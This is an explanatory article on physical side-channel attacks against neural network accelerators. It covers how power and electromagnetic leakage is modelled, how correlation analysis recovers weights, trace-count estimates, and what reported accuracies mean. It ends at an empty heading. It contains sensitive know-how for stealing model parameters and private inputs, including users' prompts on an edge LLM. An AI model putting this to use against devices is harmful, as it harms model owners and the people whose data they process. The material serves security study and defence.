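# Physical side-channel attacks on neural network accelerators: how measurement conditions affect accuracy

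## What does a neural network chip leak, and what can an attacker recover from it?

A physical side-channel attack extracts secret information from a device by measuring physical effects of its computation, such as the current it draws or the electromagnetic field around it. The attacker needs no flaw in the software. Researchers introduced these attacks in the 1990s to recover cryptographic keys from smart cards and similar small devices, and applied them to neural networks about two decades later. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of small networks on two microcontrollers from measurements of power, electromagnetic emission and timing. Later work targets accelerators, which are chips, or parts of chips, that run neural networks fast. Many accelerators are in cameras, drones and vehicles used by people who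 do not own the model inside and may want to copy it.

### The arithmetic inside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The basic operation is the weighted sum. A neuron multiplies every input x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f (the activation function):

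y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. The designer chooses its hyperparameters, such as the number, type and size of the layers, and these define its architecture. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole output of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, common in image recognition, a small grid of weights (the kernel) slides across the image, and the layer computes one weighted sum at each position. A single run applies the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel to almost 50,000 patches of a 224×224 image.

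A chip adds up a long sum in steps. It keeps a running total, called the partial sum, and at each step adds the product of the next weight and the next input. This helps an attacker, because someone who knows the inputs and the earlier weights has only one or a few unknown weights to work out at each step.

Chips store these numbers in a limited number of bits, and the format determines how many candidates an attacker must consider for each weight. INT8, a format of eight-bit whole numbers, has 256 possible values. FP16 is a 16-bit version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Its values are close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. The next number after 1 is about 1.001, and the next after 8 is about 8.008. FP16 has 35,330 values between −5 and 5, where most trained weights fall. The full 32-bit format has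 more than four billion bit patterns.

### Why the arithmetic leaks

A chip's transistors work as switches. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, current flows from the supply to charge the wires and gates connected to it, and when the bit changes back that charge drains away. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for this switching power:

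P = α · C · V² · f

The chip and its settings determine the capacitance C, the supply voltage V and the clock frequency f (here not the activation function). The activity factor α, the fraction of transistors that switch, changes from moment to moment with the instruction and the numbers it handles. Power measurements therefore carry information about both operations and data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) starts from this observation. Moving charge also produces a magnetic field, and a changing field induces a voltage in a nearby loop of wire.

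A trace is a single recording of a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions over time. A power trace usually combines the consumption of everything on the same supply line. An electromagnetic trace responds more strongly to activity near the probe, so it can isolate one region of a chip.

To relate a trace to the values inside the chip, an attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal from the data. The two common models are the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in a value's binary form, and the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which two values differ. Suppose a register, the small store that holds a partial sum, contains 20, and the next input is 5. If the secret weight is 3, the register goes from 20 to 35, or in binary from 00010100 to 00100011. The Hamming weight of the new value is 3, and the Hamming distance is 5 because five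 bits flip. If the secret weight is 4, the new sum is 40 (00101000) and only four bits flip. With an input of 3 instead of 5, the order reverses, with two flips for the weight 3 and three for the weight 4. Over a series of known inputs, each candidate weight therefore gives its own pattern of predicted highs and lows, and the attacker uses correlation analysis to find the candidate whose pattern best fits the traces.

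Which model fits depends on the circuit. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), an attack on Nvidia's small Jetson computers, associates Hamming weight with values that travel over a bus and Hamming distance with values that overwrite others in a register. The two are equal when the register starts at zero, so *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) uses Hamming weight for the first product and Hamming distance for every later sum. Both models are approximations. For example, they treat a change from 0 to 1 the same as a change from 1 to 0, although the two draw somewhat different power.

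Even a correct model predicts only a small part of what the instruments record. Brosch and colleagues split total power into a part that depends on the data, a part that depends on the operation, a constant and noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the useful part with the rest:

SNR = variance of the signal that depends on the secret ÷ variance of everything else in the trace

The noise in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) includes the chip's own work on other values. If an attacker wants the weight in one of N identical multipliers and the others process unrelated numbers, the SNR is about 1/(N − 1) even with perfect instruments. In a simulation with no measurement noise, Brosch and colleagues found that the SNR was close to zero once more than 16 multipliers ran in parallel.

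### How different chips carry out the sums

A microcontroller, the small processor in appliances and sensors, does one multiplication after another, so each one has its own stretch of the trace. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) attacked a four-layer network on an Arm Cortex-M4 that carried out each floating-point multiplication in software, as a series of integer instructions. With 171 traces, the attack recovered the exact 32-bit value of one weight with a 99% success rate. The conditions were favorable, because the target was the first multiplication of the run and the researchers had already studied 50,000 traces with known weights from the same board.

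An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, and the designer decides how many multiplications happen at once. The usual building block is a processing element, which contains a multiplier, an adder and a register for the partial sum. In a systolic array, these elements form a grid. Each holds its weight in place while inputs move across the grid in a diagonal wave, and each passes its partial sum down to the next element. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (Li, Tiwari and Orshansky, 2021) describes attacks on two such arrays built on an FPGA. With 20,000 traces, an attacker could recover all the weights from a single column of three elements. On a 3×3 grid, 460,000 traces revealed only 30% of the weights, because several elements simultaneously computed sums that depended on the same input, and their signals overlapped. An attack that first profiled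 an identical device column by column succeeded on the grid with 40,000 traces.

Commercial arrays are far larger than that. Google does not publish the design of its Edge TPU, a chip for running networks on small devices. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) inferred from the chip's emissions that it runs at 500 MHz. At that speed, a 64×64 grid of multipliers would match the advertised four trillion operations per second.

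A GPU runs hundreds of threads in parallel, each a copy of the same small program, in groups of 32 that Nvidia calls warps. At every clock cycle, a scheduler chooses which warps proceed, so a given multiplication does not happen at the same time in every run. A single INT8 instruction on the Jetson Orin Nano also multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the same running total. Four unknown INT8 weights have more than four billion possible combinations, so Horvath and colleagues assume in *BarraCUDA* that the attacker can choose the inputs when the weights are INT8.

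Parallel threads can also carry useful signal. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the units in recent Nvidia GPUs that multiply whole small matrices. Threads in a warp often work on the same weights, so a leakage model that adds up the energy of all 32 threads describes the signal better than a model of one thread.

Compute-in-memory chips do the sums with analogue currents. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studied resistive arrays, in which each memory cell stores part of a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet on a shared wire add up. A converter then turns the total into a digital number. The weights never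 travel to a processor, but the array current and the converter's switching energy both depend on the data. Wang and colleagues were able to recover the architecture of LeNet, a small image classifier, from power traces because blocks of memory that started at the same moment belonged to the same layer, and convolutional layers ran longer than fully connected ones. Power use may also reveal something about the inputs. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026), a proposal for protecting such chips, puts the difference in power between classes of digit at about 140 milliwatts.

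The evidence for this type of chip is weaker than for the others. Wang and colleagues used a circuit simulator and gave their attacker a separate power trace for every block of memory. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) still calls for validation on real hardware.

### Architecture, parameters and inputs

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, sorts the attacks by what they recover. The architecture is useful on its own because many products run a well-known network with publicly available parameters, so an attacker who identifies the network can download a working substitute. Recovering the architecture is also usually the first step to recovering anything else. Every parameter attack in the review either extracts the architecture first or assumes it is known.

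The parameters are the more expensive secret because they hold the result of training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training models on the scale of GPT-4. An attacker who has both the architecture and the parameters can run an exact copy of the model and use it to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the original model fail. When a company adapts a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, an attacker may need to recover only that subset, because the other weights are already public.

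According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), past attacks recovered only a small number of weights, mostly from the first layers, and exactly recovering a complete trained model under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

The inputs to a neural network can be private. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues), which describes an attack on the inputs of the Edge TPU, gives biometric features and medical images as examples of what such devices process. People also often run language models on their own devices to keep their prompts and the replies private. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small version of Meta's Llama model. They recovered words that the model generated and the general meaning of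 users' prompts.

The chip multiplies weights by inputs, so knowing one helps an attacker recover the other. Attacks on parameters therefore assume known inputs, while some attacks on inputs assume known parameters.

### Coarse patterns and small differences

The outline of a trace reveals the network's architecture. Layers with more multiplications take longer, and each type of layer has a recognisable shape because it fetches data differently. In a recording of the Llama model producing one token (a word or piece of a word), Alhalawani and colleagues could see the initial table lookup, the 16 main layers in sequence and the final layer that scores the vocabulary. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, call this simple analysis, which uses one or a few traces, often read by eye.

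Finer hyperparameters, such as kernel shape, are harder to recover. A kernel of height h and width w that moves one pixel at a time over a 224×224 image takes (225 − h) × (225 − w) positions, with h × w multiplications at each. A 1×4 kernel needs 198,016 multiplications and a 2×2 kernel needs 198,916, a difference of less than half a percent. When Horváth and colleagues recorded both on a commercial FPGA accelerator, the traces looked almost the same except for a slight difference in timing. Most attackers would not look for this difference because they assume kernels are square. On FPGAs and GPUs, heavy parallelism can also blur the boundaries between layers, so counting the layers often fails.

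Weights are harder to recover than the layer structure because the chip normally executes the same instructions in the same order whatever their values. Changing a weight from 0.82 to 0.83 affects only whether a few bits flip, among thousands that switch at the same time. Recovering a weight takes what Méndez Real and Salvador call differential analysis, a statistical comparison of many traces with predictions. *BarraCUDA* shows the difference on a Jetson Nano. Two convolutional layers are clearly distinguishable in a raw trace, and the signal drops almost to zero between blocks of instructions, but recovering individual weights and biases took up to 20 million traces.

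A poor measurement therefore affects some of the three targets more than others. Noise that leaves the outline of a layer visible can completely hide a weight.

### From the die to the statistics

The signal starts on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its strength varies across the surface. Horvath and colleagues in *Kraken* photographed the die of a Jetson Orin Nano in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and looked for the registers that hold the partial sums. The package and often a heat sink or fan sit above the die and keep the probe at a distance, so researchers commonly remove the heat sink. The team did not need chemical etching because the Orin Nano's flip-chip package holds the die face down and leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

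The probe is typically a small loop of wire, and its size, position and frequency range determine which currents it picks up. *BarraCUDA* found no GPU signal on the Orin Nano's surface with one probe, but did find it there with another that responds to higher frequencies. It also found the signal at capacitors beside the chip. Kurian and colleagues divided the Edge TPU's surface into a 10×10 grid and measured every square to find where the signal was strongest. An amplifier may then boost the signal, but it also boosts any noise the probe picked up.

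Next, the oscilloscope or other digitiser converts the voltage into numbers at a fixed rate. The important quantity is the ratio of this rate to the chip's clock frequency, which varies widely between experiments.

| Experiment | Chip | Signal | Clock | Samples per second | Samples per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Power | 7.37 MHz | 29.48 million | 4 |
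| Li and colleagues | Systolic array on an FPGA | Power | 1.5 MHz | 500 million | 333 |
| Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*) | Jetson Nano GPU | Electromagnetic | 920 MHz | 10 billion | 11 |
| Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | Electromagnetic | 920 MHz | 20 billion | 22 |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 processor | Electromagnetic | 1,500 MHz | about 500 million | 0.3 |

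Li and colleagues ran their FPGA at 1.5 MHz because their oscilloscope could not sample fast enough for a higher clock. Someone attacking a finished product would not be able to choose the clock speed. In *BarraCUDA*, the leakage appeared only at about 5 billion samples per second or more, and increasing the rate to 20 billion brought no improvement. The Raspberry Pi attack worked with one sample every three clock cycles, but it looked for whole words over a 22.5-millisecond window, not for single weights.

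The recording also has to start at the right moment. In many experiments the attacked device itself signals when to start. In *Guess My Weight*, for example, the firmware raised a voltage on a pin just before the network ran. A real victim's device does not provide this signal, so the attacker must find a recognisable pattern in the emissions instead. Software then shifts the traces so that the same operation lines up in all of them before the statistical analysis begins. For the Jetson Nano, recording took ten days, alignment took one to two days, and the computation then took about six minutes for each weight.

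## How does a noisy measurement reveal a weight?

Correlation analysis compares many traces with the signal predicted for each candidate weight, so it can recover a weight that is not visible in any single trace. It is called CPA when the traces record power and CEMA when they record electromagnetic emission.

### One weight at a time

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues write a kernel's partial sum after product number j as

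sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

The sum starts at s₀ = 0, and an attacker who follows the partial sums can calculate each sⱼ₋₁ from the weights already found. For a 3×3 kernel with INT8 weights, the attack therefore takes nine separate searches through 256 candidates each. If the attacker looked only at the finished total, they would have to guess all nine weights together, from about 5 × 10²¹ combinations.

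Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, used this procedure against two small systolic arrays on an FPGA. They fed in random inputs and recorded a trace for each run. For each candidate weight and each run, they calculated the new partial sum and counted the bits that differed from the old one, which is the predicted Hamming distance. Each candidate then had a list of predictions h, one per run, to compare with the list of measurements t from the moment when the register changed. The comparison uses the correlation coefficient:

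r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)² )

Here h̄ and t̄ are the averages of the two lists. The coefficient is 1 if the measurements increase exactly linearly with the predictions, −1 if they decrease exactly linearly, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The attacker picks the candidate whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, because the sign can depend on details such as the probe's orientation.

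Suppose a kernel's first weight is 5, which the attacker has already found, and its second weight is 3. To keep the example short, the attacker knows that the second weight is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Five runs might give these results:

| Run | x₁ | x₂ | s₁ = 5x₁ | Bit flips if w₂ = 1 | If w₂ = 2 | If w₂ = 3 | If w₂ = 4 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
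| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Correlation with the signal | | | | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.40 | |

Run 4 is the earlier example, where the register holds 20 and the next input is 5. No single run is enough to identify the weight. In run 1, for example, the predicted number of flips is two for both 1 and 3. Over the five runs, only the predictions for 3 follow the signal closely. The attacker can now calculate s₂ for every run and look for the third weight in the same traces, at the slightly later moment when the register changes again.

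Researchers report progress as the candidate rank, the position of the true value in the attacker's ordered list. In the example, 3 has rank 0, so the attack has succeeded. A rank of 9 would mean that nine wrong values fit better.

A real attack does the same calculation on a larger scale. The attacker does not know which sample in the trace holds the leak, so the software tests every candidate at every sample in a short window. For each FP16 weight on the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues tested 35,330 candidates at 32 samples, which required about 1.1 million correlations, each over millions of traces.

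### Weights that predict the same signal

The first weight of a sum is often ambiguous, because the register starts at zero and the Hamming distance is therefore the number of 1s in the first product. Doubling a binary number moves its 1s one place to the left without changing how many there are. With an input of 5, the weights 11, 22, 44 and 88 give the products 55, 110, 220 and 440, which each contain five 1s. These four weights give equal Hamming distances for every input that is zero or positive, and only slightly different ones for negative inputs. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues, 2023) reports the same near-ties in a simulated array with no measurement noise.

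For later weights, the register already holds an earlier sum, so doubling the new product changes which bits flip and usually breaks the tie. In measurements by Yoshida and colleagues, a first weight of −92 ranked first after about 200 traces, but its lead stayed narrow however many traces they added. The second weight, −20, ranked first after fewer than 100 traces and had a wide lead.

A mistake on the first weight carries over to the others, because every later search relies on the earlier sums. In one column of an array, the true weights were 22, 46 and 73, and the attack returned 11, 23 and 36. It halved the first weight, then found values for the other two that were consistent with that error. In their review of the field, Horváth and colleagues simulated how errors spread from layer to layer and concluded that this spread makes current methods of extracting parameters inefficient.

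Yoshida and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping several candidates for the first weight, such as the best four, and continuing the attack from each. They then chose the combination with the highest correlation at the last step. For a sum of three weights and four starting candidates, this takes three times as many correlations as the plain method. The multi-candidate attack recovered all nine weights of one array.

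On the other array, modelled on Google's TPU, this method still returned −23, −5 and −26 in two of three attempts on a column whose true weights were −92, −20 and −104. The true weights are all multiples of four, and each recovered weight is a quarter of the true one. Dividing every weight by four also divides every partial sum by four, so the old and new register values both shift by two places and the number of flipped bits hardly changes. More traces therefore do little to distinguish the two sets of weights. Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the recovered weights into a second device and checking whether its outputs match the victim's, but they knew of no study that had confirmed individual weights this way.

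In Brosch and colleagues' experiment, the FPGA loaded the next input at the same moment as the register stored the first product, and the loading dominated the trace. Even with a single multiplier and 100,000 traces, the correct first weight did not rank first. They succeeded by waiting for the second partial sum and guessing the first two weights together, which meant testing 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pairs and took about 20,000 traces.

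The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of weights guessed together. In the first convolutional layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked on the Jetson Orin Nano, the input had a single channel, like a greyscale image, and each partial sum contained only one new INT8 weight. In deeper layers and fully connected layers, each sum usually includes four new weights, which gives 256⁴ = 2³² candidates, roughly 120,000 times as many as for one FP16 weight. If the attacker can set three of the four inputs to zero, only one weight affects the sum and 256 candidates remain. Horvath and colleagues did this in their attack on a fully connected layer and recovered individual weights with about 300,000 traces on average.

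The inputs to deeper layers are the outputs of earlier ones, so the attacker cannot set them directly. Horvath and colleagues propose recording runs with random inputs and keeping only those in which the right three values are zero. Zeros are common because a popular activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If each of the three values were zero half the time, independently of the others, one run in eight would qualify, and 300,000 usable traces would take 2.4 million recordings. They did not demonstrate the method, and they extracted INT8 weights only from first layers.

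### How noise sets the number of traces

Noise lowers the correlation of the right candidate. Suppose the trace is the sum of a signal that depends on the secret and independent noise. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so on average it adds nothing to the top of the correlation formula, but it increases the spread of the measurements in the bottom part. The variance of the trace grows from the variance of the signal alone to that value multiplied by 1 + 1/SNR. The standard deviation grows by the square root of this factor, which gives

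measured correlation = noiseless correlation / √(1 + 1/SNR)

*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a review of hardware countermeasures, gives this formula and separates the two things that can weaken an attack. The SNR depends on the chip and the measurement, while the noiseless correlation measures how well the attacker's leakage model matches the real signal and is 1 only for a perfect model.

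A low correlation is still usable, because with enough traces even a small one stands out from chance. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, took a statistical approach to the number of measurements an attack needs, and the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, includes a rule of thumb for it. The standard estimate is

N = 3 + 8 · ( z / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) )²

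where N is the number of traces, r is the measured correlation of the right candidate, and z sets how certain the attacker wants to be.

The estimate uses Fisher's transformation, F(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The transformed value of a correlation measured from N traces follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 3). The curve is centred on F(r) for the right candidate and on zero for a wrong candidate unrelated to the signal. The difference between the two transformed values has a standard deviation of about √(2/(N − 3)). Setting the gap F(r) equal to z of these standard deviations and solving for N gives the estimate.

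With z = 3.719, the right candidate beats any one wrong candidate with a probability of 99.99%. A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 2,750 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000. For small correlations the estimate is close to 28/r². Since r² is nearly proportional to the SNR when the SNR is low, ten times less SNR costs about ten times more traces. For a perfect leakage model, the figures are:

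| SNR | Correlation of the right candidate | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 28,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 277,000 |

A poor leakage model also increases the number of traces an attacker needs. At low SNR, the attacker needs about four times as many if the noiseless correlation falls from 1 to 0.5.

The number of candidates matters much less. With 255 wrong candidates, the chance that at least one outranks the correct one is at most about 2.6%. Keeping the chance below 1% with 35,330 FP16 candidates requires a z of about 5, and therefore 1.8 times as many traces. For 2³² candidates, the factor is about 3.5. A long list of candidates mainly adds computing time.

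The same formula also gives the correlation from the number of traces needed. *BarraCUDA* required up to 20 million traces for an FP16 parameter, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0012. With a perfect leakage model, that would be an SNR of about one in 700,000.

Attackers can raise the SNR by repeating a run with the same input m times and averaging the traces, which leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of random noise by m. But each averaged trace requires m recordings. At low SNR the two effects cancel, so 1,000 averages of ten traces reveal about as much about a weight as 10,000 separate traces with different inputs, although the averages leave less data to store and process. Averaging repeated runs cannot remove noise from the chip's other multiplications, because these are identical each time the same input is used, so attackers must vary the inputs to average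 that noise out.

### Where the estimate is too optimistic

The estimate assumes independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, traces in which the operation always occurs at the same sample, and a known leakage model that gives the right noiseless correlation. It also assumes that wrong candidates do not correlate with the signal. In *Success through confidence*, Thillard, Prouff and Roche point out that this last assumption is false even for ciphers, where a wrong key's score depends on how its bits differ from those of the right key. In simulated attacks on the AES cipher, a formula that accounted for these relationships predicted the success rate better.

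The error can be much larger for neural networks, because similar weights give similar products. Brosch and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.79 for the right pair of weights on their FPGA with one multiplier. The standard estimate for that correlation is 27 traces, but the attack needed about 20,000 because the best wrong pair had a correlation of about 0.77. Their noise-free simulation had predicted about 0.2. Repeating the calculation with the gap between 0.79 and 0.77, instead of the gap between 0.79 and zero, gives about 10,600 traces, which is the right order of magnitude. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack unless the paper also reports the correlation of the best wrong guess.

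SNR figures from different papers are also hard to compare. In the simulation by Nešković and colleagues, correlation analysis recovered all nine weights of an array when the SNR was above 4, eight when it was between 3.5 and 4, and none when it was below 3.5. Brosch and colleagues concluded from their simulation that an SNR of 0.045 was enough on average. Nešković and colleagues counted only the random noise they added to the traces, while Brosch and colleagues counted the activity of the other multipliers as noise. Neither number is a general threshold, since an attacker can compensate for random noise by using more traces.

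A real attacker also has difficulty knowing when to stop measuring. Researchers can calculate the candidate rank because they know the true weight, but an attacker sees only an ordered list whose first entry may change as traces accumulate. In one attack shown by Thillard and colleagues, the right key ranked first after 280 measurements, but a wrong one ranked first after 420. They tested a rule that accepts a candidate only if it ranks first both with half the measurements and with all of them. The answers that passed were up to 15% more likely to be correct, but the attack produced fewer correct answers overall because it often gave none. In cryptography, an attacker can fill such gaps by trying every remaining key, but this is harder for a network with millions of weights, in which each search relies on the previous ones.

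### Detecting a leak without recovering a weight

Before attempting to recover anything, researchers often run a leakage test to find out where and when a chip leaks. The usual one is TVLA (test vector leakage assessment), which compares two sets of traces. Horvath and colleagues kept the target weight at one fixed value in the first set and gave it a new random value for every trace in the second. All other weights were zero and the inputs never changed. At each sample, the test then calculates

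t = (mean of set A − mean of set B) / √( variance of A / number of traces in A + variance of B / number of traces in B )

By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If the weight had no effect on the signal, a given sample would cross the threshold by chance about seven times in a million. But the traces for the first FP16 layer on the Jetson Nano had 400,000 samples, so we would expect two or three to cross it by chance. Horvath and colleagues therefore checked the result for a few weights by correlating the traces with the known partial sums.

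The test needs far fewer traces to detect a leak than an attack needs to recover a value. For the bias of a kernel in that layer, the test showed a clear leak with 37,000 traces, while correlation analysis needed about 5 million to bring the true value to rank 0. The test only has to tell two groups apart, but the attack has to tell the true value from tens of thousands of others, many of which predict nearly the same signal. The value of t also grows with the square root of the number of traces, so even a very small effect will eventually cross the threshold.

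Some of the leaks the test finds are useless for correlation analysis. When a chip loads a weight from memory, for example, the signal may depend on the weight but not on the input. The test detects this because the researcher changes the weight between traces. On a victim's device the weight never changes, so this part of the signal is the same in every run and correlation analysis has no variation to work with. An attacker would need another method to exploit it, such as comparing the signal with templates recorded on an identical device.

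A result below 4.5 means only that the test found no difference in the average signal with that number of traces, at that probe position and with those fixed values, so it does not show that the chip is safe.

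## What does a reported accuracy of 99% mean?

Researchers use "accuracy" for several different quantities, and a high value of one does not imply a high value of another. The 99% success rate in *Guess My Weight*, for example, is for only one of the network's 67 weights, which had the value 1.43. Fillo and colleagues recorded 5,000 traces on one board and ran the attack on 100 random selections of 171 traces each. It returned the exact value 99 times. The figure therefore reflects variation between selections of traces, but not between weights or boards.

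If each weight independently had a 99% chance of being recovered correctly, an attacker would recover all 67 weights correctly in about half of all attempts, since 0.99⁶⁷ is about 0.51. A copy of a network with 550,000 weights would contain about 5,500 incorrect weights. Whether the copy still worked would depend on how large the errors were.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Candidates and chance level | What it leaves out |
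|---|---|---|
| Share of hyperparameters right | 4 common kernel sizes (25% by blind guessing), 2 common strides (50%) | Whether the whole architecture is right, and how well an attacker would do by always guessing the most common value |
| Candidate rank of a weight | Binary: 2 candidates (50%). INT8: 256 (0.4%). FP16 from −5 to 5: 35,330 (0.003%) | All other weights, and whether the attacker already knew the earlier ones |
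| Average weight error | Guessing zero every time gives an error equal to the average size of the weights | A few very large errors |
| Correlation between true and recovered weights | About 0 for unrelated guesses | Errors of scale, and which weights are wrong |
| Classification accuracy of the rebuilt model | 10% for ten equally common classes | Whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the original |
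| Similarity of a recovered image | No fixed level, as a blank or average image may already score well | Whether a person could recognise the content |
| Guess of the input's class | 10% for ten equally common classes | The image itself, and inputs outside the listed classes |

Attacks with similar reported accuracy can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how many values each weight could have. The review by Horváth and colleagues lists attacks that recovered 99.99% or 100% of the weights of binary networks, but each of those weights has only two possible values. For 32-bit weights, the review lists several attacks that recovered only seven or eight bits, which amounts to choosing among at most 256 values. Fillo and colleagues recovered all 32 bits by assuming that the weight lay between −2 and 2 and testing about 64,000 candidates in three rounds, with finer steps each time.

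For attacks that recover an architecture, accuracy usually means the share of hyperparameters that the attacker gets right. Kurian and colleagues reported 99.91% for the Edge TPU, and ModelSpy reported 97.6% for an attack from several metres away. Both figures are for architecture, not weights. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of getting each of 100 hyperparameters right, the whole list is right only 37% of the time. A single wrong kernel shape can make the rebuilt network useless.

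A candidate rank of 0 describes one weight, and often depends on help that a real attacker would not have. In *Kraken*, roughly 10,000 traces were enough for one weight. *Kraken* also reports extracting all the weights, meaning the 288 INT8 weights of one layer, with inputs chosen so that only one weight at a time was unknown. *BarraCUDA* reports extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a network with millions. According to Qaiss and colleagues, that attack used the true values of the earlier weights when it searched for the next one. The network's weights were also random, so it had no meaningful classification accuracy for a copy to match.

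Correlation between true and recovered weights can also mislead, because it ignores scale. An attack by Yoshida and colleagues returned −23, −5 and −26 for the true weights −92, −20 and −104. Every recovered weight was wrong, but the correlation is exactly 1 because each is a quarter of its true value.

Guessing the input's class is easier than recovering the input. Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier to identify handwritten digits from the electromagnetic emissions of an FPGA that was processing them. This tells an attacker which digit was written, but not what the handwriting looked like. The classifier was right for 88.6% of 1,000 test images, while always guessing "1", the most common digit, would have been right for 12.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 99% for 0s to 79% for 5s and 9s.

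### How much error a copied network tolerates

To find out whether small weight errors matter, Horváth and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how many test images the altered networks classified correctly. They expressed the amount of noise as the correlation between the original and altered weights. Independent noise lowers this correlation to 1 / √(1 + 1/SNR), the same formula as for noise in a trace, where the SNR is now the variance of the weights divided by that of the noise.

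MobileNet, a compact network for mobile devices, needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its classification accuracy above 77.8%. By this formula, the standard deviation of the noise could be only about 3.5% of the weights' standard deviation. DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, stayed above 80% accuracy at a correlation of about 0.997, which allows a noise standard deviation of up to about 7.8% of the weights'.

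The best extraction that Horváth and colleagues knew of in 2024 reached 99.75%, so they concluded that existing attacks could not produce an accurate copy of MobileNet. They compared that figure with a correlation of 0.9994, which they treated as an "extraction accuracy" of 99.94%, although a correlation and a share of correct weights are different quantities. By the same comparison, 99.75% would have been enough to copy DenseNet-121 accurately.

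Their explanation is that errors accumulate from layer to layer. In their analysis of MobileNet, each value in the second layer combines 27 results from the first. If each result has an independent error with variance σ², the error in the sum has variance 27σ², or a standard deviation of about 5.2σ. The error grows further in deeper layers.

Some of their results fit this account. Of three versions of ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, the ones with more layers lost accuracy at lower levels of noise. But MobileNet, which they count as having 27 layers, was more sensitive to noise than DenseNet-121, which has more than four times as many. They call this counter-intuitive and conclude that a network's sensitivity depends on its whole architecture, not just its depth.

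The factor of 27 also leaves out the second layer's weights, which multiply the incoming errors before the chip adds them up. The variance of the sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. With 27 weights of about 0.2, that is 27 × 0.04 = 1.08 times σ², so the error hardly grows. The useful signal passes through the same weights, and the error matters only relative to that signal. If every layer increased the relative variance by a factor of 27, ten layers would increase it about 200 trillion times, and DenseNet-121 could tolerate almost no noise.

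Some operations remove errors. In the imperfect copies that Qaiss and colleagues examined, convolutional layers increased the share of wrong values, but the ReLU activation function reduced it. If the right and wrong values are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding can also remove errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a kernel of 576 by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the partial sums matched the originals again within a few additions. However, a step in FP16 is at most about 0.1% of a weight's value, far less than the noise that damaged MobileNet, so rounding may not remove larger errors.

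### Real errors do not look like Gaussian noise

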